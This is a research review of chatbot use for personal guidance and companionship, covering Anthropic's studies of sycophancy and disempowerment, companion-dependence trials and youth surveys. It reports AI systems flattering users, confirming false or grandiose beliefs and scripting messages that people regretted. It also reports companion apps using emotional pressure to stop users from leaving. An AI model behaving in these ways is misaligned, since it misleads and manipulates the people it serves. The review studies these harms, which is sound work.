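Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. It classed roughly 6% of these as personal guidance, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. The man's conversation would count if he asked whether to resign, but probably not if he asked only what connects his three departures.

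| Company | What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal reflection, or advice on relationships and feelings | Messages | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | Expressing something without asking for information or a task | Messages | 11% |
| Anthropic | Asking what to do in one's own life | Conversations | About 6% |

Anthropic's figure is higher than 1.9% largely because it includes health (27% of guidance conversations), careers (26%) and personal finance (11%). Only 12% of guidance conversations were mainly about relationships, which is about 0.7% of all conversations.

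Estimates of how common personal conversations are also depend on whether researchers count conversations or messages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of the public chat collection WildChat, found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to be longer than those about translation or images, so they make up a larger share of messages than of conversations.

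This kind of use may be growing. The Australian analysis found self-expression much more visible in 2025. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations that participants shared, people gradually used ChatGPT more as a companion, often to talk about mental health, though this remained less common than other uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but covers only broad topics. OpenAI's guide to the data groups personal reflection with greetings and role-play, so the data cannot show whether the 1.9% has changed.

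None of these categories is specific to conversations in which people work on their life stories. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) uses finer labels that separate advice on decisions, emotional support and reassurance-seeking. Separating these would help because someone who wants reassurance has often already settled on an interpretation.

### Flattery by topic

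Anthropic also used a model to grade the guidance conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. The model rated 9% of all the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Users objected to Claude's replies in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where users objected. This fits Osler's worry that people can press a chatbot until it confirms their story.

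Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios. Researchers tested these models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, although other changes to the model may have contributed. When one user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing, an older model flattered them, while the newer Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge.

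### Beliefs, values and actions

The most detailed study of how people hand judgment to a chatbot comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen, in three categories:

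- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Claude might assure the man that his managers were jealous, having heard only his side.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands over judgments about what is right or what matters. The man might ask whether leaving again would be selfish, and adopt the answer as his own.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that should express their values. The man might send a resignation letter exactly as Claude wrote it.

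These categories overlap with self-authorship but don't measure it. Sharma and colleagues study what happens on particular occasions, whereas self-authorship is also a capacity. Someone in a hurry may send a letter that misstates their views and still be able to write an accurate one. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat all deference as harmful, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

Researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" in every category and summarised the behaviour it found. Software grouped the summaries by similarity so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation. Anthropic published approximate rates in its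 own account of the research.

| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Reality distortion is the most common category at the severe level, but action distortion is the most common at the other two levels. This is probably because of how the categories are defined. A conversation counts as severe reality distortion if Claude merely confirms a delusional belief, but it counts as severe action distortion only if the user outsources many decisions in different parts of their life.

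Even a low rate of severe cases can add up to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day. If 0.076% of them (about 1 in 1,300) had severe potential for reality distortion, that would be 76,000 a day, or nearly 28 million a year. For comparison, more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). But the rate comes from Claude and may not apply to other chatbots, and one person could account for many of the conversations.

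The risk is concentrated in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, though a chart in Anthropic's account shows a figure nearer 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code, so 8% is a better guide for someone who mainly talks to it about their marriage.

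Disempowerment potential was also more common among users who were vulnerable, attached to Claude, reliant on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. However, the same model rated both the disempowerment potential and these user traits from the same transcript, so a sentence like "tell me what to do" could count as evidence of reliance, deference to authority and action distortion at once.

### Messages that users regretted

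Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too emphatically with what users already suspected than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. These suspicions were most commonly about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, though users' own identities and abilities were also a frequent subject. In one group of conversations, users claimed to be prophets or divine beings, Claude confirmed it, and the users made the story more elaborate after each confirmation.

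Users who left value judgments to Claude typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some of those partners may really have been abusive, as Susan's boyfriend was. The model rating the conversations could not check this, so a rating of severe does not show that Claude was wrong.

The clearest cases of harm involve messages that Claude wrote. Some users had it script whole courtships, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. About 270 conversations in the sample (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values as a result. One group of about 50 had sent love interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These phrases come from Claude's summaries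 and are illustrative, not exact quotations.

People who feel this way still have a sense of what they would have said themselves, and can see that the message was different. But their regret may also depend on how the other person reacted. Many of the messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel. If an ex-partner had replied warmly, the sender might never have felt that the words were not their own.

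Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on false beliefs, a form of reality distortion, in 0.048% of conversations. Most of these users expressed no regret and went on believing them. The researchers found no cases of users recognizing that they had adopted value judgments that were not their own, but someone might take years to notice this and might not tell Claude when they did.

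### What users liked

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. In all three categories, interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. The proportion was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

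The chatbot's agreement was plausibly part of the appeal of these conversations, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred a chatbot that took their side. But users may also have liked the warmth or the clear answers, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked more questions.

Developers train chatbots on human preferences, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that predicts those preferences. They used 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies the model scored highest did not much change how often such answers appeared. Training on this model alone would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not solve it.

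Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated interactions during 2025, rising sharply around June. This may be because users began to confide more in Claude, or because different people began to leave ratings.

### How reliable the labels are

To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every correct rating except "severe".

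Because severe reality distortion is rare, small labelling errors could greatly change its measured rate. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly labelled just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce about 1,100 false cases. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. In a separate test, the first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

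Some groups look out of place. One group under action distortion consists of people who had Claude write whole news articles for online platforms, which has little to do with handing over control of one's life. Another consists of users who told Claude to call them "Master", though it is supposed to contain users who treated Claude as an authority.

The summaries may also make conversations sound worse than they were. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes give the worst interpretation of a conversation, partly because the tool is instructed to prefer names that clearly describe harm. A model that has to find a problem in every conversation will also find one, however minor. Sharma and colleagues avoided this second difficulty by including "none" as an option in their ratings.

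### What the records leave out

All the conversations came from Claude, a general assistant, so the rates may be very different on Replika or Character.AI. In an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic found romantic or sexual role-play in less than 0.1% of conversations. Most of the December conversations also used models that now have successors.

Anthropic had a reason to play down problems because it was studying its own product, but it published the unwelcome finding that users liked potentially disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues also released their classification instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis, but outsiders cannot check the ratings against the original conversations.

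In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use its data to study their own questions. The teams received only counts and summaries, and Anthropic's staff first redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations. Staff also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading descriptions. The teams were free to publish findings that reflected badly on Anthropic.

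Even full transcripts would leave out most of a person's life. Sharma and colleagues treated each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone had asked the same question every night for a month. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional, but others may have had one without mentioning it. If the man told Claude that the resignation letter it wrote was perfect, the conversation might count as action distortion even if his sister later talked him out of sending it. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, much as Luettgau and colleagues asked participants weeks later whether they had followed the advice. An interviewer could also ask the man whether the letter still sounded like him.

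## Trials and surveys of dependence on AI companions

Anthropic's analysts looked at each conversation separately, but researchers in long trials follow the same people for weeks, and some survey teams return to users after a year. These researchers have focused mainly on emotional dependence, which means relying on a companion for emotional needs so much that being without it causes distress or impairs functioning. They usually also measure loneliness and well-being, but hardly any have asked what happens to people's sense of who they are.

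### What dependence scales measure

The MIT and OpenAI trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence by asking people to rate five statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." The researchers adapted the statements from a scale of dependence on other people. A separate scale for problematic use covered lost sleep, neglected tasks and failed attempts to cut down.

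Someone can use a chatbot for hours without being dependent in this sense. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* distinguishes heavy use from dependence because heavy use may be productive or habitual, and warns that even a high dependence score does not establish addiction or harm. A study of older adults, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, notes that affection can make people want to return to a conversation, whereas dependence concerns how much they need it to manage distress and whether they still control their use.

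Young adults who call themselves dependent on chatbots may mean something different from what existing scales measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that these scales poorly matched participants' own judgments of their dependence. Participants who described themselves as dependent used chatbots more often than the others and were more strongly motivated by saving effort. On average, they "somewhat disagreed" that they used chatbots to manage their feelings, while the others disagreed strongly.

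That kind of reliance may matter more for self-authorship. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes a scale with a separate part for cognitive dependence, which includes items such as "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first." A widow who cannot sleep until she has said goodnight to her companion would score high on emotional dependence, yet she may have firm views about her marriage and what she wants next. A manager who feels nothing for ChatGPT but consults it before every decision about his life would score low on emotional dependence, yet he is closer than she is to what Du and colleagues call handing over the work of integration.

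### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups: topics the person chose, impersonal topics such as how to explain inflation to a child, or personal topics such as what the person was most grateful for. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study and met its requirements.

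The chatbot version clearly affected how long people talked, but whether it affected how they felt is much less clear. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. In March 2025 Fang and colleagues reported slightly less loneliness and dependence among voice users than among text users who spent the same amount of time. But six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice and unusually long with text, so this method partly compares average voice users with keen text users. An apparently later abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes.

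The results for time spent talking were more consistent. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with a dependence score about 0.1 points higher on the five-point scale. Long conversations may have caused these differences, or people who were having a bad month may have talked more.

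The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely overall. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they also missed any change in the first few days. The average at that point was 1.45 out of 5, but a few participants could still have had serious problems. For a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

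### Liking it less and wanting it more

A British trial changed the chatbot's behaviour much more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less relationship-seeking in small steps. At one end of the range it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a strong interest in the user. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

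In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to repeat it. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, so it may have been a reaction to the coming loss of access more than a steadily growing need.

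The topic mattered as well as the warmth. The table shows average differences in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold | Personal topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

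Reliance here meant that people followed the AI's advice, used what it had told them, or wanted to bring it their problems before the next session. The effect of personal topics on reliance grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Of the outcomes in these trials, reliance comes closest to handing over decisions, and it depended more on whether people brought the model their problems than on whether the model acted like a friend. A company could therefore make its chatbot less friendly and still have users who rely on it to work out what to do in their lives. But people have more reason to act on advice about a quarrel with their sister than on a discussion of tax policy, so some of the difference between topics was to be expected.

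People clearly noticed the companion's memory, but it made little difference to their attachment. Four weeks may be too short for a companion to build the kind of account of a person that worries philosophers.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a quarter of people would fall into this group if each trend rose or fell at random. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Warm models produced this pattern in about four more people per hundred than cold ones, and warm models combined with personal topics in about nine more. But a person could fit the pattern with only a slight rise in sadness at parting, which is far from the unbearable emptiness described on the dependence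 scale.

After a month, the warm models were no better or worse for people's emotional or social health than the cold ones. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. As in Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, talking to an AI about personal problems did not improve well-being more than talking to it about something else.

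### When users say goodbye

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Saying goodbye can be harder on commercial companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues' *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six popular apps, including Character.AI and Talkie. The researchers had a GPT model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 farewells per app.

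Five of the six apps sometimes replied to a user's farewell with emotional pressure, and those five did so more than a third of the time on average. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed for an answer to a question, and others carried on as if the user had said nothing about going. The one app that never did this was designed for well-being, so a companion evidently does not need this behaviour to work.

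De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on people in controlled chats. The most effective replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye up to fourteenfold, mainly by making them curious or angry. Enjoyment did not explain the increase, so time spent in an app is a poor measure of how much people like it. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. However, these were short chats with unfamiliar companions, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel guilty rather than annoyed.

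For most people, a reply such as "you're leaving already?" is only a nuisance. The man who left chemistry suspects that he always leaves when things get difficult, so he could take it as more evidence about his character, even though every user who closed the app would get the same reply.

### Relief from loneliness

The best-known evidence in favour of companions, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also comes from De Freitas and colleagues. It compared people who talked to an AI companion with people who spent the same short time on other activities. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a further study, people felt less lonely after talking to the companion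 on each day of a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

The comparison with a stranger gives a different result over a longer period. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned people to text either a chatbot or a randomly chosen person every day. Texting a person reduced loneliness over time and worked better than texting the chatbot, according to Petrova's (2026) review, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Petrova notes that the pairs had met briefly in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A human texting partner can also become a friend or introduce someone to other friends, which is probably a large part of why strangers are worth talking to.

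Other trials have compared using a companion with using no AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to Replika or played word games for three weeks, and the researchers found no significant overall effect on their social health. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a long one that compared users of sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs with people who used none. Sycophantic advice made dealing with people seem like harder work. The style of a companion may therefore matter as much as whether someone uses one.

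A user can feel better after each evening's conversation and still grow more dependent on the companion over a year, because mood and dependence are different things. Suppose a man who moved to a new city last spring has few friends nearby. He tells a companion about his day at nine o'clock and feels better by half past. A questionnaire at that point would record a real benefit. But the relief also gives him a reason to open the app the next evening, and on Thursday he may turn down a drink with a colleague because he no longer feels so bad about staying in. By December he may know nobody in the city and need the evening conversation more than he did in June. Feeling better could instead give him the energy to accept the invitation.

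### Following users for a year

Surveys can cover these longer periods, but lonely people are more likely to start using companions, which can make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose people who never use companions average 40 on a loneliness scale of 0 to 100, and people who become users average 60 before they start. If the companion lowers users' loneliness by 5 points, a survey will show them at 55 and everyone else at 40.

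*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI and found that those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarizes the result as applying to people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. These people are also the most likely to have had low well-being before they downloaded the app, so the survey alone does not support the headline's claim that companions "may worsen" loneliness.

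In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When people felt less socially connected, their use of chatbots for company tended to rise later. When their use rose, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, as measured by a single question. But use did not predict a significant decline in social connection, which was a broader and more stable measure. The results support the idea that loneliness leads to chatbot use more strongly than they support the reverse, though Folk and Dunn advise caution because their analyses were exploratory.

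In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. How much they used it at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, but those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

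Zhang and colleagues conclude that lost time with people mainly explains the link between companion use and lower well-being, but their own estimates make this doubtful. For intensity of use, time with people accounted for −0.02 of the association in standardized units. The remaining −0.06 was three times as large, though not statistically significant. The researchers also measured time with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether companions had replaced friends or friends had drifted away first. The results are also uncertain because almost two-thirds of the sample dropped out. Most of those people had left the recruitment platform, and those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who did not.

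Users who like their companions tend to describe a different experience. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that 71% mentioned no harm. The most common harm was emotional dependence or addiction, at 9.5%. Someone who has lost friends because of their companion might not realize it, or might not want to say so in a community that celebrates such relationships.

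### Dependence and a clear sense of self

Psychologists have a standard measure of self-concept clarity, the degree to which people's beliefs about themselves are clear, consistent and stable over time, that would help to connect dependence with identity. A person with low clarity might feel confident at work on Monday but be unable to say on Wednesday what they are good at. Clarity should fall as dependence grows if dependence on a companion weakens the sense of self, whereas low clarity should come before the dependence if people with an unclear sense of self look for someone to tell them who they are.

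Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 612 companion users in China for *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*. Those who were more attached to their companions reported a clearer sense of self (a fairly strong association, β = 0.51) and less loneliness. In interviews before the survey, one user said that talking to the companion had made them clearer about what they cared about. The researchers also found occasional confusion when people relied on the companion's suggestions.

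The survey's measure of attachment overlaps with dependence, because it includes items on feeling upset after a day without chatting as well as on feeling understood. The result is therefore weak evidence against the fear that dependent users lose track of who they are. But everyone answered only once, so people with a clear sense of self may form attachments more easily, to software as well as to people.

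The sample also looks unreliable. Participants were supposed to have used their app for at least six months, yet 39% said they had used it for three months or less. Almost a quarter were over 65, a quarter had doctorates, and the answers to nearly every background question were spread about evenly over the options. Real users of companion apps are unlikely to answer this way, and people clicking at random would produce similar results. Random answers alone could not produce such strong associations between the scales, but this sample is a poor basis for conclusions about companion users in general.

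*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes surveys that point the opposite way, in which people with lower self-esteem reported more problematic chatbot use. But self-esteem is slightly different from a clear sense of self, because someone can have a very clear and very low opinion of himself. These surveys also cannot show whether the low self-esteem or the problematic use came first.

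In *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, Guan (2026) had some participants write 80 to 150 words about themselves, which ChatGPT turned into a picture. Others made a picture of a fictional person or a neutral subject, or only looked at one. The first group reported a slightly clearer sense of self, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, both immediately afterwards and two to three days later. But of the groups in the main tests, only this one had written about themselves, so the writing alone could have helped. Another group wrote a self-description and saw no image, but Guan left it out of those tests. The experiment did not involve AI companions or dependence.

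No study therefore appears to have tested whether emotional dependence on a companion makes people's sense of self weaker or less clear. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues could have learned a good deal by adding a twelve-item questionnaire on self-clarity to their surveys. Trials of that length would still miss slow changes, and researchers cannot ethically make people dependent on purpose. So they would also have to follow existing users for years and check whether changes in dependence came before changes in self-clarity.

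Even a good result on clarity would leave doubt about self-authorship. One item in Liu and colleagues' survey is "I know who I am clearly." The man might disagree with it while he is still trying to work out why he left three times, then strongly agree if he accepted his companion's first explanation and stopped wondering.

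## Identity formation in adolescents and young adults

A 36-year-old man who left chemistry has had about twenty years of practice explaining himself to other people. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot why she keeps falling out with her friends has only recently become able to answer that sort of question. If the chatbot always answers for her, she may miss some of the practice people need to learn to do it themselves. Or she may learn faster with help, as younger children do when a parent reminisces with them.

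### How a life story develops

A six-year-old can tell a good story about a birthday party. The psychologists Tilmann Habermas and Susan Bluck argued in *Getting a Life* (2000) that children cannot yet join such episodes into the story of a whole life, and that this ability emerges in adolescence. A nine-year-old asked about her life may say that she comes from Leeds, got a dog and broke her arm. At 16 she may say that she gave up swimming after her parents' divorce because she was sick of adults arranging her week, and that she chose her own school subjects for the same reason. Her later account gives a cause for her decisions and a theme that connects them, though she could be wrong about either.

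Habermas and Bluck argued that people begin to form life stories in adolescence for both cognitive and social reasons. Adolescents become able to think about personality in the abstract and to reconcile facts about themselves that seem to conflict. They also come under pressure to choose a course, a job or a partner, and to justify the choice to others. Habermas and de Silveira (2008) later asked 102 people aged 8, 12, 16 and 20 to tell their life stories, and the older groups told more coherent ones.

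Identity commitments are unsettled at this age and don't develop steadily. In a 2010 meta-analysis of research on identity statuses, Jane Kroger and colleagues found that about 36% of young people in long-term studies moved to a more mature status, 15% moved back and 49% stayed where they were. A chatbot that a 17-year-old consults about her future could speed up, delay or reverse a change, and any of these would look fairly normal to an observer.

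### What surveys count as a companion

Survey estimates of the share of young people who turn to AI for company or emotional support range from 3% to 72%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the survey questions.

For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, asked teenagers how often they interacted with AI companions. According to Michael Robb, its head of research, the definition they saw included chatting about their day, talking through feelings, designing a character and role-playing with one from a favourite show. The survey excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. A teenager who told ChatGPT about their day could reasonably have counted as a user, and so could one who had role-played with a cartoon character once for five minutes. Only about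 a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction and relationships, including role-play and practising conversation, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, and treated companionship as one of several uses of AI (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, writes both that 33% "used it as a companion" and that 33% "had an AI companion". The second claim is stronger, because someone who chats to Gemini on a bus ride has used AI for company but has no continuing relationship with it. Young Life, a Christian youth organization, found a similar figure in its own survey for young people who say they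 have a companion (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

Other researchers asked about AI use during distress. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students, and its *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports how many used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. RAND researchers asked whether people used AI for mental-health advice when they felt "sad, angry, or nervous" (PsyPost, *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*). The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a separate survey with the company Surgo Health, and Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports one from England.

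| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Ever using an AI companion | 72% |
| Gallup | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Young Life | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Saying they have an AI companion | Over a third |
| Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
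| RAND | US, ages 12–21 | Using a chatbot for mental-health advice | One in eight |
| Surgo Health and Jed Foundation | Ages 13–24 | Using generative AI for mental health | 12% |
| England | Adolescents | Using a chatbot for mental-health support | Nearly 3% |

Many teenagers who talk to a chatbot when they feel overwhelmed would not call this mental-health support. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old recalls being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" He would count in the Jed Foundation's student survey but might well have answered no in the English survey.

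The students in The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, so they may not be typical of the country. A different survey, by Common Sense Media (2026), found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI. The polling company recruited these children through their parents, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). That is a sensible way to reach nine-year-olds, but a teenager who keeps an AI boyfriend secret from her parents might not mention him in a survey she received through them.

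In the same survey, NPR reported, nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had nearly three-quarters of children by age 13. Many children therefore start using them before the age at which, according to Habermas and Bluck, they can tell a whole life story. An 11-year-old today could learn to tell one with a chatbot always available, unlike the participants in the studies of how life stories develop.

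For most young people, a chatbot is one co-author among several. In the Gallup survey, 93% had a close friend they saw in person, and only 4% had close digital ties but no such friend, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). Young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than others, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether the loneliness came first. Opinions of these companions varied by country. Nearly half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of young people in Poland.

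Gallup found that 68% had asked AI for advice, twice as many as had used it for company. The advice figure may have the most bearing on self-authorship. Much of that advice was presumably about phones and homework, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to rely on an AI more when they brought it personal problems, and this affected their reliance more than the AI's friendliness did. A teenager who finds the idea of an AI friend ridiculous may still ask an AI whether to break up with her boyfriend.

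### Telling no one else

Friends can help a young person test a chatbot's interpretation of her only if they hear about it. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) reports a survey published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who used a chatbot for mental-health advice had told no one. If a chatbot has told one of them that she pushes people away before they can leave her, people who have seen her with her friends have no chance to disagree.

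The 63% had kept quiet about using the chatbot, however, and may still have told someone about the problem. A girl might tell her sister about the same quarrel but not mention ChatGPT because she finds using it embarrassing. Sandle reports that in England AI seemed to supplement other sources of help, not replace them. The findings of the survey with Surgo Health were bleaker, with 65% saying they had turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI.

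Some young people have friends but don't want to wear them out. Research by the Rithm Project, reported by the American broadcaster KRDO, suggests that feeling like a burden drives risky use of AI more than isolation does. One 24-year-old man went back to AI after "people got tired of me complaining about the same thing". He understandably preferred to complain where he wouldn't tire anyone, but his friends' impatience also gave him information. A friend who hears about the same job for the fifth time, for example, may ask when he is going to leave it, which may push him to decide.

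### Trying out identities

Privacy can also make it easier to explore an identity. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates talked to a person face to face, a person online or the companion chatbot Replika. Those who talked to Replika worried less about the impression they were making. This could matter a lot to a 19-year-old who wants to say for the first time that he no longer believes in God. With a classmate, he would have to manage the other person's reaction while still working out whether he means it.

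Less worry does not necessarily make people more open, though. In another experiment that Smith and colleagues review, people told a secret to either a chatbot or a person, and the secrets were equally intimate. In a comparison of Replika with human partners, apparently the same experiment as the one on self-presentation, students liked the people more and found them more responsive, although the chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone. Smith and colleagues suggest that people value acceptance more from someone who could have withheld it. If so, a chatbot may be a good place to practice telling people something about oneself, but its approval will probably mean less than a friend's.

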